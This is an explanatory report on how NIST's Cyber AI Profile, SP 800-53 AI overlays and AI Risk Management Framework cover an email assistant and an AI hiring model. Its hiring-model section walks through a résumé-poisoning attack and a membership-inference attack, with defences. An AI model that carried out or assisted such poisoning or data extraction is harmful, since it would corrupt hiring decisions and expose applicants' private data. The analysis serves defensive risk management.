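| **Evidence it leaves** | Current and Target Profiles, and a plan for closing the gap | Security plans, settings, logs, scan results and an assessor's findings | Records of intended use, test results, impact assessments and incident reports |

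The second row matters most for how the documents relate. NIST describes the overlays as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability "of information and users". Including users suggests a concern beyond data, but the three properties still limit which harms count. Suppose the email assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has missed the deadline for a refund. She loses money, but nobody has stolen or altered any information and the service is running normally, so an assessor using the overlay may have nothing to record. Under the Generative AI Profile, this error is confabulation, and the company should have tested for it.

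The Cyber AI Profile includes some problems that can occur without an attacker. In the row on identifying threats (ID.RA-03), Megas and colleagues warn that an AI system may give unexpected output when its input differs from its training data, which can happen by accident. In the row on general staff training (PR.AT-01), they want security analysts to learn to spot hallucinations. The overlays have less scope for covering accidents, although NIST can still mention them when it explains a control.

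The different kinds of evidence are an advantage if people share them, because a manager deciding whether to keep using the assistant needs both security assessments and performance tests. The manager can learn from an assessor's report that the assistant could not open the contracts folder on the day of the test, but not whether its refund advice was correct. A test of 500 refund questions can measure how often the advice was right, though the manager would still need to find out who could have changed the model since.

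### Information security as one risk among twelve

The Generative AI Profile covers these risks:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenisation (outputs becoming too alike)
7. human-AI configuration, such as people trusting a system too much
8. information integrity
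9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration, which concerns third-party data, models and software

The order of the list implies nothing about importance.

In the Generative AI Profile, NIST divides the information security risk into two parts. The first is that generative AI can make attacks on other systems easier, for example by helping people find software flaws or write phishing emails. This corresponds to Thwart in the Cyber AI Profile. The second, which corresponds to Secure, is that generative AI is itself a new target, since attackers can poison a model's training data or inject prompts. Defend has no counterpart because the Generative AI Profile is about risks, and using AI to protect a network is mainly an opportunity. The risks it does bring, such as people relying too much on the tool, appear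 under other headings.

AI 600-1 places some of a security team's work under risks other than "information security". Leaks of personal information come under data privacy, and compromised components come under the value chain. The Cyber AI Profile has a whole Category for supply-chain security, with ten outcomes. A company that gave its security team only the "information security" actions from AI 600-1 would therefore split up work the team probably already does together. The actions' labels reduce this problem, since one action can be labeled with several risks.

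The word "integrity" causes more confusion. In SP 800-53 it is about tampering, but in AI 600-1 "information integrity" is about whether people can trust the content they see, and the risk includes large-scale disinformation. A fabricated news article that nobody has altered since it was stored would have intact integrity under SP 800-53 but would still threaten information integrity under AI 600-1. SP 800-53's System and Information Integrity family has almost the same name as the AI 600-1 risk, but much of it concerns software flaws, malicious code and monitoring.

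The suggested actions in AI 600-1 are generally broader than controls. One action under Measure 2.7 is to use red-teaming to test whether a system resists prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction and other attacks, and whether people could use it to attack others. NIST doesn't set how often to do this or what result is acceptable, but an overlay could. A company could reasonably take the purpose of a test from AI 600-1 and the frequency and pass mark from an overlay, once NIST publishes one for generative AI.

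The Cyber AI Profile cites AI 600-1 in only two rows, PR.AT-01 and PR.AT-02, both about training staff. Both citations are in the Thwart column and refer to the same suggested action, on identifying harms from synthetic or altered content such as deepfakes. The choice makes sense because staff need to recognise faked voices and videos. But AI 600-1 has more direct advice on security, including the red-teaming action, and the Secure column doesn't cite AI 600-1 at all.

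### Wider concerns inside the Cyber AI Profile

Megas and colleagues exclude considerations beyond cybersecurity from the Cyber AI Profile, but privacy, bias and ethics still appear in several of its rows. This may not contradict the exclusion, because some of these concerns are already in the CSF's outcomes and others affect whether a security tool works.

#### Privacy and civil liberties (GV.OC-03)

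This CSF outcome requires an organisation to understand and manage its legal, regulatory and contractual requirements regarding cybersecurity, "including privacy and civil liberties obligations". Its priority is 3 under Secure and Thwart, but 1 under Defend.

Under Secure, Megas and colleagues note that the law on AI is still developing in areas such as privacy, copyright and training. They give more definite advice under Defend, where they say that defensive tools should handle logs and sensitive data in line with privacy obligations, including rules on consent and on combining data, and that audits should cover AI-specific needs such as explainability. They also suggest using AI to summarise legal requirements and speed up audits.

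The priority of 1 under Defend is reasonable because a defensive tool may read the messages and logins of everyone in a company, most of whom have done nothing suspicious. But the email assistant also reads people's messages, and the same outcome gets a 3 under Secure. NIST acknowledges that the Defend priorities may mix risks with opportunities, so the 1 may partly reflect how useful AI could be for compliance work.

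None of the advice in the row is specifically about civil liberties. For example, it doesn't mention whether a tool that looks for insider threats might flag employees for contacting a union. GV.OC-03 also covers only existing obligations. If no law or contract forbids a harmful use of employees' data, a company could use the data that way and still achieve the outcome. Under the AI RMF, it would have to consider the effect on the employees.

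#### Bias in evaluation data (ID.IM-01)

This outcome is about finding improvements from evaluations. The Profile gives it a 2 under Secure, and there advises organisations to consider possible biases in their evaluation data. It also warns that accuracy often doesn't fully reflect whether a model performs well enough.

The row's general considerations include a warning about a common measure called the F1 score, which combines two others. For a phishing filter, precision is the share of flagged emails that really are phishing, and recall is the share of phishing emails that the filter flags. The formula is:

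F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A phishing filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72, the same as a filter with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The first misses four in ten phishing emails, while four in ten of the second's warnings are false alarms. A company that looked only at the F1 score would think them equally good, although one might suit a bank and the other a busy newsroom.

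This advice also helps with fairness, but only partly. Suppose the company tests the filter only on emails by native English speakers. ID.IM-01 should prompt someone to notice this bias in the data. After adding other emails, the company might find that the filter blocks twice as many legitimate messages from people writing in a second language. The row doesn't advise the company on whether that is acceptable or tell it to ask who bears the errors. Measure 2.11 in the AI RMF is specifically about evaluating fairness and bias, so a company using both documents would have a reason to examine the difference further.

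Bias appears in two other rows. Under PR.AT-01, the Profile recommends that analysts learn to spot bias in AI output. Under PR.PS-06, on secure software development, it lists bias towards certain inputs as a new performance consideration. In all three rows, the Profile treats bias mostly as a problem with the quality of the system's answers.

#### The ethics of suppliers' models (GV.SC-06)

Before signing a contract for an AI product, an organisation should investigate the supplier. Under Defend, this has a priority of 3 and includes testing the product for vulnerabilities, "ethical alignment" and effects on performance.

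Megas and colleagues don't explain what ethical alignment means or how to test it. It could mean that a model refuses harmful requests, that its decisions are fair, or that it fits the buyer's own code of ethics. A company could reasonably test for any of the three. The four SP 800-53 controls in the row cover acquisition, external services and supplier assessments, so they are unlikely to clarify which meaning is intended.

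The phrase is also oddly placed. It applies to cyber defence products, but the advice under Secure, which covers AI products in general, mentions only the supplier's trustworthiness, openness and methods. A company that followed the advice literally would check the ethical alignment of a tool that blocks malware but not of an assistant that writes to its customers. This is probably a drafting accident. If NIST wants to keep the phrase, it could move it to the general considerations and refer readers to the AI RMF for what to test.

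### What a crosswalk can prove

A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one document to items in another. NIST publishes one between the CSF and SP 800-53, and AI 600-1 lists its suggested actions by AI RMF subcategory. There is no detailed crosswalk between the Cyber AI Profile's outcomes and the AI RMF.

Other organisations have filled some of the gaps. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on September 1, 2026, matches 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including some from NIST. A company could look up prompt injection and see which controls in its existing framework apply. OWASP also suggests using the crosswalk to find gaps in coverage. But the company has to start from a vulnerability, and it may not find one to look up when the manager asks the email assistant which staff are most often ill, because the manager is using the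 assistant as designed, with valid permissions.

An entry in a crosswalk shows that its compiler saw a connection between two passages. It doesn't prove that meeting one requirement meets the other, that a company has met either, or that the safeguard works. A crosswalk still saves work, because a company that has already written an access policy can see which other requirements the policy might help meet. It also shows which outcomes have no match.

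GV.OC-03 illustrates the first of these limits. The SP 800-53 controls in that row include the first control from each of the catalogue's 20 families, which covers policies, procedures or plans. One of these, MA-01, covers the maintenance of equipment and systems. An organisation with a good maintenance policy has therefore implemented a control that NIST matches to privacy and civil liberties obligations, but the policy would not show that the organisation respects its employees' privacy. The link makes sense only because GV.OC-03 covers legal requirements of every kind, some of which may affect maintenance.

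The same 20 controls appear in seven other rows, including ID.IM-01, so joining two crosswalks can produce useless matches. A company might match ID.IM-01 to Measure 2.11 because both concern bias in evaluations. If it then followed NIST's links from ID.IM-01 to the controls, it would match fairness to equipment maintenance, even though each link is defensible on its own. Software that combines crosswalks automatically could produce many such matches, and a dashboard might then count them as coverage.

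A better crosswalk would specify the type of relationship. For instance, least privilege (AC-06) is only a small part of Measure 2.7. Fairness testing under Measure 2.11 can use the same data as ID.IM-01 but has a different purpose. If NIST includes these distinctions when it adds the revised AI RMF to the Cyber AI Profile, organisations will be able to see which AI RMF outcomes their security work satisfies and which need more work.

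### Running them as one programme

Even without a complete crosswalk, the Map function of the AI RMF is a good place for an organisation to begin, because it covers what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, which the security team also needs to know. With that information, the company with the email assistant can choose its Focus Areas in the Cyber AI Profile and judge how much harm a leak would do.

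Several pieces of work can then serve more than one purpose:

- **The data inventory.** Records of where training data came from can help the security team investigate poisoning. Legal staff can use the same records to check consent and copyright, two concerns that AI 600-1 treats under privacy and intellectual property.
- **Red-team tests.** If the testers include biased and false answers as well as prompt injection, their report can inform decisions about fairness and reliability. They will need different expertise for this, and probably more time.
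- **Logs.** These may show an attack in progress. They may also show how often employees correct the assistant's drafts, which is a useful sign of its reliability.

Logging is another reason somebody has to be in charge of the whole programme. Under DE.CM-03, the Cyber AI Profile recommends monitoring how staff use AI tools, in case they share sensitive data. Under PR.PS-04, it suggests that defensive logs include the contents of requests and responses. An employee who asks the assistant to help with a letter about her medical leave may not expect the security team to read it. More logging makes an attack easier to investigate but worsens the privacy problem. The company could keep full records for only a few days, or restrict who can open them, but a security team working alone may never consider the trade-off.

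The Cyber AI Profile connects to wider management through GV.RM-03, which covers including cybersecurity in enterprise risk management, the process by which an organisation's leaders compare all its major risks. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to integrate "AI risk management" into their existing practices and structures. This term is broader than AI security and could include use of the AI RMF. Under Defend, they also advise organisations to formally report AI security threats and how well AI-specific controls work.

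The row gets a 3 in all three Focus Areas. A large company with an established risk committee probably doesn't need to hurry, but this outcome should come much earlier for a company whose security and AI teams have never met, because the rest of the joint programme depends on it.

#### Shared risk registers

Organisations usually bring risks together in a risk register, which lists what might go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and who is responsible. NIST (2025) explains in its guidance on cybersecurity risk registers that documenting the likelihood and impact of threats this way helps an enterprise prioritise and monitor its responses.

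On October 22, 2026, NIST released a draft revision of SP 800-221 that extends the approach to other technology risks, including AI. Comments are due by December 7. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) describes how risk registers from individual systems and organisations can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The approach covers cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains, industrial equipment, connected devices and AI (NIST, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment*, 2026).

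Before the current AI projects, NIST had listed AI risk beside cybersecurity, privacy and supply-chain risk in a 2022 draft of a companion document, SP 800-221A. Listing AI separately helps because not every AI problem has to be treated as a security problem. However, Witte also emphasises that cybersecurity governance should be central to all risk management. If the security team runs the register, the company will need to let people who understand fairness and safety add to it.

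NIST wants organisations to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks in a shared register. These terms can distort the comparison when the harm falls on someone other than the organisation.

Suppose the email assistant poses two risks, using invented figures. There is a 5% chance each year that an attacker will use it to steal contracts, which would cost the company $2 million. There is also a 50% chance that it will wrongly refuse refunds to 1,000 customers who write in a second language, which would cost the company $20,000 in complaints and corrections. Multiplying likelihood by cost gives $100,000 for the theft and $10,000 for the refunds, so the theft looks ten times as serious.

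But if each of those customers loses $300, their total loss is $300,000, and the expected loss is $150,000 a year. That makes the refund problem the larger of the two. The company might even save money by leaving it alone, since it keeps the refunds it should have paid. Reputational damage could give it a reason to fix the problem if newspapers reported the story, but many of the customers may never find out that the assistant treated them differently.

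The company can fix this by adding a column to its risk register for harm to people outside the company, and by deciding in advance how much such harm is unacceptable regardless of the cost to itself. The AI RMF gives it a reason to add the column. Without that column, the refund risk could be in the same register as the theft and still never reach the top.

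## What does each document catch in one AI hiring system?

One of NIST's two use cases for predictive AI is a model that screens job applicants. The model is a good test of the documents because it can go wrong with or without an attacker. The overlay and the Cyber AI Profile both help protect against corrupted training data and leaks of personal data. If the model has learned from past hiring to favour one group, the employer needs the AI RMF, because the overlay mostly covers bias introduced by later changes.

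### The system

In its January outline, NIST (2026) describes a model that scans résumés, predicts candidates' success and automates the initial screening. The employer updates the model after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. NIST gives little more detail, so this version fills in the gaps:

1. An applicant uploads a résumé to a public website.
2. Software picks out details such as education, previous jobs and skills.
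3. The model gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants above a cut-off go on to a recruiter, and the rest get a rejection email.
4. Recruiters hold interviews and record who did well and who got a job.
5. Every month, a training pipeline adds these results to the training data and produces a new version of the model.

Anyone can send in a résumé, so the employer cannot limit its data to sources it trusts. The model also gets no data on how rejected applicants would have done, because no interview takes place that could reveal a wrongful rejection.

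The table lists the most relevant parts of each document. The last column suggests who should do the work, because the documents mostly leave that decision to the employer.

| Failure | Overlay | Cyber AI Profile | AI RMF | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crafted résumés corrupt later updates | SA-11(02), SI-04(02), CM-04 | GV.SC-01, DE.CM-09, PR.DS-11 | Measure 2.4, Measure 2.7 | Engineers who run the training pipeline, with the security team |
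| Someone extracts applicants' data | SC-07(10), possibly SI-19(06) | PR.DS-10 | Measure 2.7, Measure 2.10 | Security team and privacy officer |
| The model favours one group | CM-04, if a change causes the bias | ID.AM-08 and ID.IM-01, in part | Measure 2.11 | Head of hiring, with data scientists and lawyers |

### Crafted résumés

Only applicants who reach an interview affect this model's next update, so fake résumés must pass the screening to corrupt it, which may not be hard. Someone with a grudge against a college could submit 200 excellent fake résumés from its "graduates", accept the interviews and never turn up. If the recruiting software records a no-show as an unsuccessful interview, the updated model may associate the college with poor results and start rejecting its real graduates.

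Several of the overlay's controls would not stop this attack. NIST links least privilege (AC-06) to data poisoning, but this attacker needs only the access that every applicant has. Under SI-03(08), NIST wants software to check incoming data for system commands, but the fake résumés contain none. NIST may also add SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The employer can require a format, but it can't accept applications only from people it already trusts.

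Threat modelling (SA-11(02)) is more promising. A developer who asks how outsiders could influence the training data might notice the problem with no-shows before anyone exploits it. The employer could then record no-shows separately and leave them out of the training data. Under SI-04(02), NIST wants automated tools to identify attempts to poison the model. If a college usually produces five applicants a week, 200 should trigger an alert. As part of the impact analysis under CM-04, the employer could also run each new version on a fixed set of old résumés before installing it. A sharp drop in scores for applicants from one college would be a good reason to delay the update.

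The Cyber AI Profile (Megas et al.) is clearer about where the danger comes from. Under GV.SC-01, it treats all the data that goes into a model, during training or use, as part of the model's supply chain. An applicant is therefore a kind of supplier, one the employer has never vetted. GV.SC-01 has a priority of 2 under Secure. DE.CM-09 has a priority of 1, and its advice includes monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack.

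The employer will also need the backups that PR.DS-11 covers. Without them, it may know its model is corrupt but still have to search years of interview records for the fake ones.

The engineers who run the training pipeline should be responsible for this risk, since they decide which records enter the training data. But they depend on recruiters to record no-shows correctly, and few recruiters would think of that as a security task.

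### Extracting applicants' data

Membership inference relies on the fact that a model is often more confident about records from its training data than about similar records outside it. Suppose a manager wants to know whether an employee has interviewed with a competitor. The manager gets access to the competitor's scoring tool through a friend, then submits the employee's résumé and several slightly altered copies. If the original scores 0.97 and the copies score about 0.80 (invented figures), the original may well have been in the training data. Only interviewed applicants enter that data, so the employee probably interviewed there.

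SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration, is the main overlay entry for this attack. Its advice to test for planted data is especially relevant here, because anyone who applies for a job and gets an interview can add data to the system.

The simplest safeguard is to show recruiters only "interview" or "reject", so the manager can no longer compare 0.97 with 0.80, although results near the cut-off may still reveal something. NIST could cover this under SI-15 (Information Output Filtering), which is on its list of possible additions. The employer can also use AC-06 to limit who may use the scoring tool, and SI-04(02) to flag an account that submits nearly the same résumé 30 times.

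Some of the proposed privacy controls would also help. PT-04 covers consent, so applicants could choose whether the employer may train its model on their résumés. Under PT-03(01), the employer tags personal data with its authorised uses. The training pipeline could then skip any résumé that an applicant submitted for one vacancy only, so that the résumé's data could not leak from the model.

SI-19(06) covers differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide each person's contribution to a result. Under the standard definition, a training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results:

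P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, including the employee's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11, so the manager would learn very little from the model. With ε = 5, the factor could be as high as 148, so the guarantee is much weaker. SP 800-53 doesn't set a value for ε, so an employer could add a token amount of noise and still say it had implemented the control. If NIST includes SI-19(06) in the overlay, it should at least advise organisations how to choose ε.

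In the Cyber AI Profile, the most relevant row is PR.DS-10, on protecting data in use, which has a 1 under Secure. Megas and colleagues point out that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it trained on. So an employer that keeps applicants' files on a restricted server should restrict the model too, which is easy to forget when the model looks like a file of numbers. But an employer that reads only the Secure column will miss the row's advice on leaks, including output filtering and access control, because it is in the Defend column, which concerns security tools.

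The privacy officer should decide which personal data the model may learn from. The security team should control access to the scores and run the extraction tests.

### A model that learns from biased hiring

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 people from each of two groups apply. The model passes 150 from group A and 90 from group B, so the selection rates are 30% and 18%, and group B's rate is 0.6 times group A's. This gap arose without any tampering, because the model learned from ten years of hiring decisions by managers who preferred people from group A.

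#### The four-fifths rule in 2026

Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Group B would need a selection rate of 24%, or 120 people selected instead of 90, to reach 0.8.

The ratio does not account for sample size. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap this large between two groups of 500 would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times. With 50 people in each group and the same pass rates, 15 and 9 would pass. The ratio would still be 0.6, but a gap of at least that size would occur by chance about one time in five.

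The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. A low ratio does not by itself make a hiring procedure illegal. Mondaq explains that if a procedure has an adverse impact, the guidelines require the employer to show through a formal study that the procedure is related to the job.

The guidelines are now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The office objected that employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and that this pressured them to discriminate by race. The government's personnel agency, OPM, then removed references to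 the guidelines from federal hiring rules.

The EEOC is preparing to withdraw them too, and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but none appears to have come out by early December. About two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed approval of data collection under the guidelines until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

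An employer can still use a ratio of 0.8 as a warning sign, but being above or below it doesn't determine whether a model is lawful. Even if the guidelines were withdrawn, employers would still face liability for disparate impact, or harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). The law firm Ogletree adds that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory. An employer can therefore use it to check whether its model favours group A, whatever happens to the guidelines.

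#### Does CM-04 catch the bias?

The sample overlay mentions bias once, in the discussion of CM-04. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, "potentially introducing bias, drift or impacting the accuracy of the outputs". NIST therefore expands the impact analysis to cover the data pipeline, the model's behaviour and overall risk.

An analysis under CM-04 could catch bias introduced by an update. If last month's model had a selection-rate ratio of 0.9 and the new one has 0.6, an analyst who compares selection rates will see the difference. But if every version has had a ratio of 0.6, there is no change to find. The employer could sensibly treat the introduction of the model as a change to its hiring process, but the analyst would then need a standard for judging the ratio, which CM-04 doesn't provide.

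Slow changes are also a problem. A ratio that falls by 0.02 each month drops from 0.9 to 0.6 in 15 months without any single update looking alarming. The employer should compare each new version with the first approved one as well as the previous month's.

In SP 800-53, staff with security or privacy responsibilities carry out impact analyses. They may never have calculated a selection rate, and NIST's entry on these analyses doesn't suggest that they calculate one.

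The overlay's entry on quality metrics, SA-15(01), could be more effective, since NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that fails the metrics they set. That depends heavily on which metrics the employer chooses, and NIST doesn't define "success" in the hiring use case. If the employer measures how often the model agrees with managers' past decisions, a model that copies their preference for group A will score higher than a fairer one. The same control could block the biased model if the employer added a minimum selection ratio, but the employer would have to get that standard from outside the overlay.

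#### Do the privacy and data-quality controls catch it?

Consent (PT-04) does little to prevent bias, because a model can favour group A even if every applicant agreed to the use of their data. Data tagging (PT-03(01)) can help indirectly. The employer needs to know each applicant's group to calculate selection rates, but a privacy team trying to minimise personal data might want to delete that information. The employer could instead tag it for fairness tests only and keep it out of the training pipeline.

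SI-18 comes closest to the problem. Under this control, an organisation checks that personal information is accurate, relevant, up to date and complete. The checks might find that group B's records are missing qualifications more often, and correcting them would help. But a record that a manager rejected someone in 2019 can be accurate. The employer's mistake is to treat the rejection as proof that the person was unsuitable, and checking records one at a time won't reveal that. The relevance check is more promising because it might prompt someone to ask why an applicant's postcode affects the score.

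Differential privacy (SI-19(06)) could make the model slightly less fair. The noise it adds obscures patterns more in a small group than in a large one, because there are fewer records to average over, so predictions for a minority may lose more accuracy.

These controls can improve the data, and CM-04 can catch an update that makes the model worse. None of them requires the employer to check whether the original model was fair. The overlay catches this failure only if a change causes it or the employer adds its own fairness standard.

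#### What the other two documents add

The Cyber AI Profile goes a little further. ID.AM-08 has a 1 under Secure, where Megas and colleagues emphasise data quality in systems that make automated decisions, so that mistakes and bad data do not spread. They list SI-18 among the controls there. Under ID.RA-04, they include "error-amplifying feedback loops" among the new attack vectors, but a loop can form here without an attacker. Of the 240 applicants who pass the screening, 150 (62.5%) are from group A, although the two groups applied in equal numbers, so the next update will include fewer examples from group B. A thoughtful security team could treat these rows, along with the advice on biased evaluation data in ID.IM-01, as reasons to investigate, but none of them recommends comparing selection rates.

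Measure 2.11 in the AI RMF directly covers fairness and bias. Measure 3.3 calls for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal. Manage 2.4 calls for someone to be responsible for overriding or switching off a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. The AI RMF doesn't set an acceptable ratio, so the employer has to choose one.

The head of hiring should be responsible for that decision. A data scientist can calculate the ratio, but the fix may be to change what the model predicts, for instance from "a manager hired this person" to "this person was doing the job well after a year". The employer would need to check the performance ratings behind the new prediction for bias too.

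### What would an AI RMF review miss?

An employer could follow all of this fairness advice and still be vulnerable to both attacks. The AI RMF mentions data poisoning and the theft of training data as common security concerns, so a competent reviewer should not ignore them. But it gives far less detail than the security documents on how to find these problems.

A review that concentrates on accuracy and fairness could easily miss the no-show attack. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants really attended the targeted college. If the model wrongly rejects all of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most two percentage points. Selection rates by race and sex may hardly change, since the college's graduates are a small and mixed group. A reviewer monitoring the model's behaviour under Measure 2.4 might see nothing unusual. To find the attack, someone has to examine the incoming résumés or notice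 how many candidates failed to turn up, which SI-04(02) and DE.CM-09 are more likely to prompt.

The manager may be able to extract personal data about one employee after another without affecting the model's performance. A privacy review under Measure 2.10 would probably cover the consent notice and how long the employer keeps résumés, but it might not cover how precise the scores are or how often one account can submit the same résumé. The Generative AI Profile suggests red-teaming for similar attacks, but an employer with a predictive model may have no reason to read it. Under SC-07(10), the employer has to test for exfiltration at a set frequency, and an assessor can ask to see the results.

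## Who has to follow these documents?

Nobody has to follow the Cyber AI Profile or the AI overlays just because NIST publishes them. Federal agencies do have to use SP 800-53 and the CSF, the documents that the overlays and the profile are based on, and many companies have to implement SP 800-53 controls before they can sell to an agency. The AI RMF is voluntary for companies, though a company in Texas can use it as part of a legal defence. Agencies have to follow White House memoranda that cover many of the same topics as the AI RMF.

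### SP 800-53 in federal agencies

SP 800-53 gets its legal force from three other documents:

1. **The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)**, from 2014. Agency heads must protect information and systems in proportion to the risk, and must comply with the government's mandatory security standards. This includes systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf.
2. **FIPS 200**, one of those mandatory standards. It sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, and agencies must meet them by selecting controls from SP 800-53.
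3. **Circular A-130**, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the president. In its 2016 revision, OMB tells agencies to follow NIST's standards and its 800-series guidelines. Agencies normally have a year to apply new material to existing systems, but new systems must comply from the start.

National security systems have separate rules, which also draw on SP 800-53.

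An agency that installs an AI assistant on a moderate-impact system has to address AC-06 (Least Privilege), with or without an AI overlay. It can tailor the control but has to document its reasons. Before the system goes live, a senior official reviews the remaining risk and decides whether to authorise it. The agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, evaluates the security programme every year. A poor evaluation leads to criticism in Congress and pressure from OMB, but agencies aren't fined under FISMA. The authorising official can also take an unsafe system out of service.

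A finished overlay would not automatically become mandatory. NIST states that organisations "are not required to use" the overlays. Circular A-130 requires agencies to follow NIST guidelines, but NIST plans to publish the overlays as interagency reports (NISTIR 8605 and its companions), which are outside the 800 series. Agencies have to follow those reports only when OMB tells them to.

An overlay could still become binding for a particular agency or system if the agency adopts it as policy, writes it into a contract, or includes it in the system's approved security plan. It may also influence agencies without any of these steps. Once NIST has published a list of controls for data poisoning, for example, an inspector general could reasonably ask why an agency's plan for a predictive model doesn't address that attack.

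### Cloud suppliers and FedRAMP

SP 800-53 applies to cloud companies through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In FedRAMP's traditional process, a company implements a set of SP 800-53 controls, an independent assessor tests them, and an agency decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, but each still makes its own decision.

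FedRAMP sets its own baselines, which are larger than NIST's. Its moderate baseline for the fifth revision of SP 800-53 has 323 controls and enhancements, compared with 287 in NIST's. The additions include SA-11(02), which covers threat modelling by developers, and CA-08(02), which covers red-team exercises. A cloud supplier may therefore have to do both, while an agency running a similar model on its own servers does not.

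These requirements don't mention AI. A supplier could hire a red team to attack its network and never test whether a hidden instruction can hijack its AI assistant. An AI overlay could close that gap, but only if FedRAMP or the agency adopted it. Since 2025, FedRAMP has been developing another route, called 20x, in which suppliers provide largely automated evidence for a shorter list of security indicators. An overlay written control by control would fit this route less easily.

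### The Cybersecurity Framework

In 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required every agency head to use the CSF "or any successor document" to manage cybersecurity risk, so agencies now have to use CSF 2.0. They don't have to use the Cyber AI Profile, because the order doesn't cover Community Profiles. The duty to use the CSF is itself fairly loose, since agencies choose their own methods. Agencies have a more practical reason to take the CSF seriously, which is that inspectors general organise their annual evaluations around its functions.

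Companies can choose whether to use the CSF unless a contract or a regulator requires it. Some states give legal protection to companies that use it. Since 2018, companies in Ohio have had a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the CSF or SP 800-53. A 2025 Texas law, SB 2610, protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) after a breach if they had a suitable security programme. The CSF is one of the frameworks that qualify for businesses with 100 to 249 employees.

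### The AI RMF and OMB's memoranda

Congress asked NIST in 2020 for a voluntary AI framework, and the AI RMF creates no duties of its own. OMB sets the binding rules on trustworthy AI for federal agencies.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI for screening federal job applicants is high-impact. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The impact assessment must cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, they must stop using any system that falls short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

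An agency could organise most of this work under the AI RMF's Map, Measure and Manage functions. But it has to comply with the memorandum, so even a thorough AI RMF programme would be insufficient without an appeals process.

A second memorandum, M-25-22, covers AI purchasing. Agencies have to include contract terms on matters such as the use of government data and dependence on a single vendor. In December 2025, OMB issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, which adds requirements for language models on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

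### State laws

#### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent, so the biased hiring model's selection rates would not by themselves establish a violation. The employer could still be liable under employment law.

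Under one of the act's defences, a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. The second option matters for the hiring model because that model is predictive rather than generative. The AI RMF should qualify as a recognised framework.

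This defence is narrower than a general safe harbour, because a company that follows the AI RMF can't use it if it learns of the violation from the attorney general rather than through its own review. The defence also fits oddly with an offence that requires intent, since a company that meant to discriminate would already know without a review. It is probably most useful when one team or employee acted without the rest of the company knowing.

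Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. The Legislature has had no regular session since the one that passed the act, and the next begins in January 2027.

#### Colorado

Colorado gave the AI RMF a larger role in its 2024 AI Act, but removed that role before the act took effect. The act would have required companies using AI for important decisions to take reasonable care, which they could have demonstrated with a risk-management programme consistent with the AI RMF, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed the act's replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026.

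Colorado's new law does not require reasonable care, risk-management programmes or annual impact assessments. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* points out that it also has no affirmative defences, so following the AI RMF no longer earns a company any specific protection. Instead, companies must tell people when AI materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, loans or healthcare. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the AI's role within 30 days. People can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision.

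Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law excludes certain uses of AI for cybersecurity and fraud prevention. Some tools in the Cyber AI Profile's Defend area may therefore fall outside the law, even when they affect individuals.

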